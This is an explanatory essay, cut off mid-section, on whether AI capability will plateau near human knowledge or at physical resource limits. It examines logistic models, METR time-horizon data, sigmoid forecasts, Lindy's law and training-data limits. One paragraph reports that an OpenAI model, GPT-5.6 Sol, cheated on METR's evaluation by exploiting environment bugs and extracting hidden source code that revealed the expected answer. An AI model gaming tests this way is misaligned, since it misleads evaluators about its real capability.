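# Where growth in AI capability would stop: near human knowledge or at the limits of physical resources

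## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, but it cannot improve forever in a finite world. Its capability will eventually level off near a maximum, called the growth ceiling, and people who study AI disagree about how high it is. Some expect AI to level off at about the sum of what humans know, because AI systems learn from material that humans produced and because new knowledge takes time to gather. Others expect AI to improve far beyond what any human mind can do, until it reaches the limits set by energy, matter and the physics of computation. The height of the ceiling matters for safety because many of the most serious warnings about AI concern systems far more capable than people, and a low enough ceiling would rule such systems out.

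*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) puts the question in a form that both camps can accept. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and says he has little experience with AI safety, published the post on 31 May 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He starts from bacteria in a petri dish, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. He argues that all exponential growth meets a similar limit, so the open question is when AI's growth will flatten. He writes that a limit that takes hold only once AI has used up the resources of the universe would be "a bit too late for us".

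Hartmann believes that AI capability will stop growing near the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". A magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim, the human-knowledge ceiling, covers everything from a tenth of what humans know to ten times as much. He names five constraints that he thinks will stop AI there: compute (the available processing power), algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world. He pictures AI at this limit as an extremely intelligent person who somehow knows everything humanity knows.

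The rival, older answer is a resource ceiling, which depends on the energy, matter and physical efficiency available for computation. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) examines the idea that machines might rapidly surpass us. He accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but argues that speed and intelligence might still rise to the limits of what is physically possible. He thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

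Thomas Larsen, who replied to Hartmann the day after the post appeared, agreed that growth would follow an S-shaped curve and eventually level off. Unlike Hartmann, he expected this to happen far above the human level.

### The logistic curve

The usual model of growth under a ceiling is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s for populations. For AI capability it reads:

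dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

A is capability at time t, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k is the growth rate when nothing limits it, and K is the ceiling. Ecologists call K the carrying capacity, which OpenStax's free calculus textbook defines as the largest population that an environment can sustain indefinitely.

While A is tiny compared with K, A/K is close to zero and the bracket is close to one. The equation is then nearly dA/dt = kA, which is exponential growth, with A doubling at regular intervals. As A rises, the bracket shrinks, and growth approaches zero as A approaches K. OpenStax illustrates this with the white-tailed deer of Kentucky. A herd with plenty to eat and no hunters doubles every three years, but the herd in the example is already close to its carrying capacity, so the equation gives an increase far short of a doubling over three years.

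Starting from a level A₀, the solution is

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) · e^(−kt))

and its graph is the S-shaped logistic curve. The curve climbs most steeply at its inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling. The reason is that kA(1 − A/K), drawn as a graph against A, is a parabola that touches zero at A = 0 and at A = K, so its peak lies midway between them. Take a ceiling of 100 and an early doubling time of one year. At A = 10 capability rises by about 6 points a year, at 50 by about 17, and at 90 by about 6 again. In percentage terms the growth rate falls all the way, from 62% a year to 35% to 7%. The inflection point is only where the yearly gain in points stops getting bigger.

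Raising K tenfold, with k and the starting level unchanged, delays the inflection point by only about 3.3 of the early doubling times, since a factor of ten is a little more than three doublings. The logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, but other S-shaped curves may not. The Gompertz curve, which biologists often use for tumours, rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling.

AI faces several limits, and the binding limit is the one that growth reaches first. Suppose that data would stop AI at 10, electricity at 10,000 and the physics of chips at a billion, on a scale where the human level is 1. Data is then the binding limit, so doubling the electricity supply would not raise the level at which AI stops. Electricity would begin to matter only when somebody found a way around the shortage of data.

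Hartmann writes that anyone who predicts exponential growth has to assume there are no constraints, whereas a single constraint is enough to stop it. He is right about endless growth, but this doesn't settle how high the ceiling is, because Larsen also accepts a constraint and puts it higher. Having five candidate constraints helps Hartmann's case, since any one of them might stop growth near the human level, but he still has to show that at least one does. A commenter under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* doubted that he could, writing that there is little empirical evidence for or against things like a natural limit to the growth of knowledge, and so no basis for using them to exclude a high endpoint.

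A shortage also does not limit growth if something else can replace the scarce input. Hartmann grants that better algorithms could sustain growth after chips stop improving, so he rests his argument on data, which he says neither algorithms nor chips can replace.

Other constraints slow growth without capping it. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that self-improving AI will race far ahead of humans, counts bottlenecks among his reasons. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains the term by noting that the narrow neck of a bottle determines how fast liquid can leave. The neck doesn't affect how much eventually leaves. A constraint that works this way is a speed limit, which bounds how fast capability can rise but not how high. In the logistic equation, a speed limit lowers k and leaves K unchanged. Hartmann's point that laboratory tests take a lot of time could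 be about k, K, or both.

### Four things a ceiling can apply to

The equation simplifies capability to a single letter. People who talk about a ceiling for AI may mean a limit on its test scores, its knowledge, its effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) or its power to change the world, and these need not level off together.

Test scores often stop rising because they are close to the highest score the test allows. Hartmann told the doubting commenter that infinite compute applied to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would give a model not much better than the latest competition entry. He was making a point about scarce information. But MNIST scores can't exceed 100%, and they levelled off years ago while image recognition in general kept improving.

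Knowledge is limited by what has been observed. Until somebody samples a lake, an AI system cannot know how many fish live in it, even if its compute doubles every year.

Conversely, effective compute can stop growing while knowledge continues to grow. If a country could build no more power stations and its programmers had already found the best algorithms, its effective compute would be at its ceiling. But its machines would keep running, and each month of telescope images they processed would add to their knowledge.

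More intelligence does not always bring more power. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, and more intelligence would not help. Hartmann similarly argues that even if AI's intelligence grew exponentially, its power would level off because the world is unpredictable. Power can also outgrow intelligence. A system stuck at the level of one good engineer could run as a million copies, which could together build things that one engineer cannot.

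Chalmers faced the same problem when he tried to state his argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing. He points out that people care about an explosion of machine intelligence because of particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace. If programming ability is the capacity that improves itself, because better programmers write better programming systems, the others will grow only as far as they correlate with programming ability or with the ability to build systems that have them. He suspects that enough of them will grow, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

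Hartmann and Larsen may disagree partly because Hartmann writes mostly about knowledge, while Larsen's reasons for a high ceiling are mostly about processing. Larsen notes that computers run much faster than neurons, and that people learn from far fewer examples than current AI does, which shows that better algorithms are possible. An AI that knew roughly what humanity knows and thought a thousand times as fast as a person would be consistent with much of what each of them wrote.

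### Units and measures

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. The unit is convenient because multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. Larsen cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that algorithms were improving by 0.4 OOMs a year as of 2023. That improvement alone would raise effective compute 2.5-fold in a year. If the supply of computing power also grew by one OOM that year, effective compute would rise by 1.4 OOMs, or 25-fold.

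Counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) requires a scale. Effective compute has a rough one, since engineers can count operations and compare how many two programs need for the same result. Knowledge and intelligence have no scale that everyone accepts, so "ten times the human level" is vaguer than it looks. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore asks for a measure that agrees well enough with ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent. Hartmann's "give or take a magnitude" also has to be read as assuming such a measure.

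Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers recasts this as a chain in which each system builds a successor more intelligent than itself. If every generation gains 10%, the 49th has more than a hundred times the intelligence of the original. He also considers gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, in which case intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. So recursive self-improvement can have a low ceiling of its own if returns diminish quickly enough. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns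 are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he expects early gains, if anything, to grow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is more doubtful. The hypothesis is that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he argues that its assumptions about growth lack support.

One widely used measure of actual progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because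 it requires more reliability.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The curve describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it has no bearing on whether progress over the years is logistic.

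A time horizon has no built-in maximum, so it can keep rising after a percentage score would have reached 100. But it is still a kind of test score. METR calculates it from over a hundred software tasks, so it is a poor guide to how much biology a model knows or what effects the model could have in the world. METR also occasionally revises the measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

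### Limits between the two answers

Plenty of other limits lie between the human-knowledge ceiling and the resource ceiling. Investors may refuse to pay for the next generation of data centres, or the electricity grid may fail to keep up. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, distinguishes the ceiling of silicon technology, which has dominated for several decades, from the ultimate limits to computation. If engineers reached the silicon ceiling and then moved to a different kind of hardware, K in the logistic equation would jump to a higher value, and the flattened curve would climb again.

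## Whether the ceiling can be read from the progress curve so far

If AI capability follows a logistic curve, its ceiling, K, is hard to estimate by fitting the curve to past progress while capability is still far below K. That early part of the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, whether K is low or high.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

Take an exponential and two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. All three start at 1 with the same early growth rate. When the exponential reaches 10, the curve with the low ceiling stands at 9.2 and the curve with the high ceiling at 9.9999. The ceilings differ by a factor of 10,000, but the curves differ by only about 8%. More generally, when the exponential stands at E, a logistic curve that also started at 1 has fallen behind it by the fraction

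(E − 1) / (K + E − 1)

This fraction stays small until capability is a good part of the way to K. With K = 100, the logistic curve is half the height of the exponential only once the logistic curve has reached about 50.

Anyone working from real data must also estimate the early growth rate, which hides most of the 8%. If the curve with the ceiling of 100 starts out growing 4% faster, it reaches 10 at the same time as the exponential and differs from it by no more than 3% before then. A measured doubling time of 196 days could therefore come from an exponential, or from a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 188 days that will level off at 100.

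Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to tell these apart. In January 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. An 8% shortfall would be 26 minutes, and METR has since revised the estimate by about that much, to 293 minutes. Measuring more models only partly helps, because METR gives them largely the same tasks, and a few unrepresentative tasks can push many estimates in the same direction.

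A longer record doesn't solve the problem either, because the size of the slowdown depends on how close the present level is to the ceiling. By the logistic equation, if the ceiling were ten times today's level, percentage growth would now be only 10% slower than at the start, and a doubling time that began at 196 days would have lengthened to 218. METR's data show larger changes, in the opposite direction. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts METR's old estimate of about 3.3-fold growth a year with roughly tenfold growth since 2024, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

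### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future.

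This fit implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the inflection date, and its time horizon is 214 minutes in METR's January estimates. By those estimates, the ceiling would be about seven hours at most.

Ge and colleagues did not want to rest their case on one curve, so they also built a model of why progress might flatten. It separates a system's base capability, which comes from training on more data with bigger models, from its reasoning capability, which comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this kind of training in September 2024. For a model with release date d, the time horizon h is

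h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and the two γs are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. In their preferred version, b and r are both sigmoids. The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling up data and model size was running out of steam just as reasoning arrived, and reasoning then kept the total growing. It will level off too unless another breakthrough of similar size comes along.

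A theorem in the paper shows how several flattening technologies can look like one exponential. It concerns the product of n sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Percentage growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product at first grows n times as fast as each component. Each component stops contributing to growth once it flattens, and the product levels off after the last one. But growth in this simplified version slows at every step, while METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can accommodate the speed-up because reasoning enters late and has its own growth rate.

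Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the horizon on the curve and METR's estimate. They also tried versions of the two-part model with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimises | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in the horizon | 27.37 |
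| Two-part model, sigmoids | Probability of the observed task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, splines | Probability of the observed task results | 511.80 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Probability of the observed task results | 2,874.67 |

The single sigmoid looks far better than the rest, but it is the only curve whose fitting procedure minimised the quantity in the last column. The bottom row shows how much this matters. The two-part model with exponentials reduces to METR's exponential if reasoning contributes almost nothing, so it could have scored about as well as that curve. It scored more than eight times worse because its fitting procedure minimised a different quantity. Squaring the errors also gives most of the weight to the latest models. A 10% miss on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the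 sum, while a tenfold miss on a horizon of one minute adds only 81.

The researchers concede most of this. They say that the comparison is not fair, that they evaluated every curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning capability needs much more validation. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". In the abstract, they still disclaim any rigorous forecast.

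### What happened after the forecast

The single sigmoid failed within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the preprint, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In May METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours". METR does not consider its tasks reliable for measuring longer horizons, and had already described them as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Progress was also faster than the old exponential trend. A METR employee calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have put the best model at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

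The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that, so results from the spring could not distinguish the two forecasts. By the summer, good measurements were scarce. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, too few to place it on a curve METR had built from 228 tasks.

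METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and presented results on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, gives the main findings. METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

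This result counts against the two-part model because it comes more than four months after the forecast begins to flatten. The evidence applies mainly to tasks with answers that a computer can check. Judgement has no comparably long record, so a plateau there would be hard to recognise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has not flattened either. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

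Anthropic's own index has accelerated more sharply. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Readers also cannot verify much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

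Even an acceleration this large depends on which models are plotted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate of progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

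A rising curve rules out only the ceilings it has already passed, so none of this shows that the ceiling is high. A time horizon of 16 hours rules out a ceiling of seven hours, but it is equally compatible with ceilings of 100 hours and a million hours.

### The argument from how long the trend has lasted

The blogger Scott Alexander used the failure of the single sigmoid in a more general argument. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that this lets us predict when. He ranks three forecasts that predicted the end of a trend too early. Ge and colleagues' forecast comes first, followed by forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that installations would level off. Third are the United Nations' projections of falling birth rates, which kept predicting that the decline would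 ease while it continued at the same rate.

These examples show that people can see a plateau where there is none, but Alexander chose them because they failed. Working out how often such forecasts go wrong would also require the successful ones. He also gives some cases of real flattening. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record has stood since ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h. Airspeed also shows why it is hard to find a single K, because propellers and turbojets each reached a limit before a better technology replaced them. Somebody who fitted a logistic curve to propeller aircraft could have estimated their ceiling correctly and still underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

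Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. When people don't understand that, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, so he expects about seven more. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%, though he wonders what that assumption would even mean here.

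The 22% can be reconstructed by assuming that a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of surviving another s years. Its chance of surviving another T years is then one half, as Lindy's law requires. With T = 7 and s = 2, the chance of survival is 7/9, which leaves a 2/9, or 22%, chance of an earlier end. The same number follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted seven years and has less than two left, we are in the last two-ninths of its life, and the chance of that is 2/9. Alexander illustrates this with a geyser. A passer-by who reads that it last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour.

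The assumption most open to doubt is that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. AI has become expensive and important, which is why people ask whether its progress will stop, but money or electricity might also run short under those conditions. If trends attract this kind of attention late in life, Lindy's law overestimates how much longer they will last. It could also underestimate this if trends make news soon after they take off.

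The result also depends on the starting date. Alexander says that the clock for a mysterious trend should start at its last change of shape. METR's time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, so counting from then gives T = 2 and a 50% chance of another change within two years. Counting from 2017, the year he gives for the first GPT model, lowers the chance to 18%. Lindy's law does not specify which date to use.

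Estimating a ceiling from Lindy's law also requires a growth rate, because the law predicts only how long a trend will last. At one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 11 in two more years and about 4,000 in seven. On Alexander's assumptions, then, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the trend ends before time horizons grow 11-fold and an even chance that it continues past 4,000-fold growth. This range is very wide, and the end of the trend may not be a ceiling, because a trend can also end by speeding up, or by slowing to a lower rate that continues for decades.

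Still, I think Alexander is right that a sceptic who says AI will stop below a certain level should do more than say that "all exponentials become sigmoids". They should either explain what will stop it or, if they treat AI as a black box, explain why they expect progress to end sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

### The choice of axis

The arguments so far assume that equal steps on the vertical axis stand for equal improvements in capability. Critics of these graphs object that AI capability has no such scale, which is called an interval scale. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but marks on a maths test usually don't. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but the two extra marks may represent a lot of mathematics or very little. If the same is true of AI, measurements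 can show which of two models is better but not by how much, and the shape of the curve depends on the units.

Time horizons and the Epoch index show how large the effect is. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles for about every five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. The same progress is therefore a straight line on Epoch's graph and an exponential on METR's. This is because Epoch fits the same kind of logistic curve as METR but reports a model's ability directly, whereas in METR's formula the ability is the logarithm of the time horizon.

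The inflection point that Ge and colleagues looked for disappears under this change of axis. If time horizons follow a logistic curve, the slope of their logarithm falls from the start, so the logarithm has no inflection point. The claim that the inflection point has passed can therefore be true when progress is measured in hours, yet meaningless when it is measured in index points.

An hour is a fixed unit of time, but treating it as a unit of capability has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 12. If hours measured capability, that gain of about seven hours would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Critics suggest that the exponential trend may reflect how people work, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A child who is still learning multiplication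 might need years to solve a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon, yet few people would say that the student is thousands of times better at maths. Employers pay for work by the hour, however, so the time horizon may be the more useful measure for economic questions.

The choice of units affects a plateau less than it affects the bend before it. If the best systems stop improving altogether, nearly every reasonable measure will stop rising. But anyone who estimates K in advance has to infer it from the bend.

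In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested part of this problem by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did on all 12 measures they used.

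Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The flat stretch mostly affects systems from the GPT-4 era, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. More important for the ceiling, they point out that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than METR's, which ran up to about 30 hours. If it rises more steeply, time horizons will seem to level off even though AI is improving as fast as before. If there is another flat stretch, time horizons will jump without any breakthrough.

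Naam calculates from company data on everyday work that AI systems reach 80% success on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below the hours that the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains were about equal in percentage points, but the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved.

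### From curves to causes

Better data would narrow the error bars, but the choice of axis and the possibility of a new technology would still make the ceiling uncertain. An estimate of the ceiling therefore has to start from whatever might stop growth. Epidemiologists, for example, can predict the end of an epidemic before the curve bends because they know how many people are left to infect.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* makes a small argument of this kind. It predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Its reason is that a company can increase a small budget item much faster than its total budget. This claim is about the speed of growth, and it can be checked against both spending and test scores.

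In its assessment of Anthropic, METR also looked for possible causes of a slowdown. Infobae reports that it saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would substantially slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. A 12-month forecast also covers only a small part of the range between the two proposed ceilings. Hartmann argues for the lower ceiling on the grounds that AI learns from what humans have already written down, a limit that would apply whatever the curve looks like today.

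## Whether learning from human data caps AI at human knowledge

The main argument for the human-knowledge ceiling is that AI systems learn from what people have written, so they can't learn more than that writing contains. Hartmann gives the example of someone with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest. That person would become very good at identifying plants but wouldn't discover quantum physics. An AI trained only on pictures of trees wouldn't discover it either, even with a hundred times today's computing power.

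His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models get their knowledge from human text.
2. That text is finite, and developers have already used much of it.
3. Other recordings of human life would add little, because people have already condensed what they learned into writing.
4. A simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so practice in simulations can't take AI beyond current human knowledge.
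5. AI will therefore end up as something like a single mind that holds all human knowledge.

A commenter on Hartmann's post pointed out that humans did get from identifying plants to quantum physics. It took many generations, each building on the last, and people had to gather information that no rainforest contained. The commenter still agreed with Hartmann that AI could not gather new information at an exponentially increasing speed. But this history shows that learners can go beyond what their teachers knew if they have another source of knowledge, so the argument depends on whether AI has one.

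### How much text is left

Developers measure text in tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 English words. In 2023 Hartmann cited an Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out the following year. Epoch had estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised that estimate to 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and scientific papers, which increased the estimate about fivefold. They had also found that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five.

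Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that models would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how companies train their models. Companies often train a smaller model on more text because it costs less to run than a larger model that performs equally well. A modest amount of this "overtraining" would exhaust the stock by 2027, and an extreme amount would have exhausted it by 2025.

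Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2026 to 2032 as the range for when public text will run out, and reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the stock much lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and describes current training sets as approaching that limit. This figure is not directly comparable with the estimate of 300 trillion, which includes an allowance for training on the same text more than once. On either estimate, developers will run out of public text within a few years if training sets keep growing as they have.

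According to the OECD.AI post *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, organisations hold even more data in private databases than there is on the public internet. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use private messages at scale, because doing so raises legal problems and competing companies control the messages. New web pages help less than they used to. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

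Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Hartmann relies on a 2022 result from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when he claims that more compute is useful only with more data. DeepMind's researchers fitted this formula to the performance of many language models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. If D stops growing, the last term stays fixed, and the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β however large the model becomes. This ceiling supports Hartmann, but developers can still shrink the middle term by building bigger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens,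 this could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before performance levels off.

*But won't we run out of data*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a shortage of text would only cause a delay. Like Larsen, it points out how efficiently people learn, and it adds that AI companies have the money to look for better methods. This is a good answer to the worry about running out of text, but a weaker one to the claim that human data caps AI at human knowledge, because a model that needed only a tenth of the reading to learn everything in a library would still know only what was in the library. Hartmann answered Larsen in much the same way.

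Developers can also have AI models write new training text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that this synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pre-training, when a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Mixing human and synthetic text can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished models are no better than those trained on human text. Synthetic text has proved more useful after pre-training, when developers train a model in particular skills such as reasoning.

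*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports more encouraging results from two models of 8 billion parameters, each limited to 10 billion tokens of ordinary documents. One model was trained on the documents four times, and its test scores levelled off or rose only slowly. The other was trained on them once, with written-out reasoning added to the text, and kept improving, especially in mathematics. An existing AI model wrote the reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from that model's own, much larger training set. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports sustained gains from text that a model generates from a fixed collection of human writing. The generated text has to be faithful to its source, so it helps a model learn what people wrote but adds no new facts.

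### Cameras, microphones and instruments

Hartmann argues that recordings would add little, even if every human being wore a camera and a microphone. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so eight billion people who each recorded 16 hours a day would produce about 14,000 trillion tokens daily, or 46 times the estimated stock of public text. Hartmann objects to the quality of this data. He thinks that an AI that had already read everything would mostly get better at gossip, and might learn of some discoveries a year before their publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies quality as the difficulty, since a single video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

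But books leave out practical knowledge as well as gossip. Surgeons and mechanics know many things that nobody has put into words, and video would record some of them. This is still human knowledge, so learning it would not take AI past Hartmann's ceiling.

Recordings of nature are a greater problem for the view that human data caps AI at human knowledge, because they can contain facts that nobody knows. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, most of which no one had measured. The predictions vary in accuracy, but many are good enough for biologists to use. AlphaFold depended on those decades of laboratory work, but it shows that AI can get much more out of a set of measurements than the people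 who made them.

### What imitation can add

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model that learns by imitating people can become better than the best of them. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300, and a third on players up to 1,500. The models weren't given a board, a list of the rules or the players' ratings.

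The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. The models that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, though one passage in the paper puts the first model at about 1,450. The model that had learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a move other than the one it gives the highest probability. If a model gives a move probability p, at temperature τ it plays that move with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between two blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time. At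 0.001, the setting that produced the high ratings, it almost always plays the best move.

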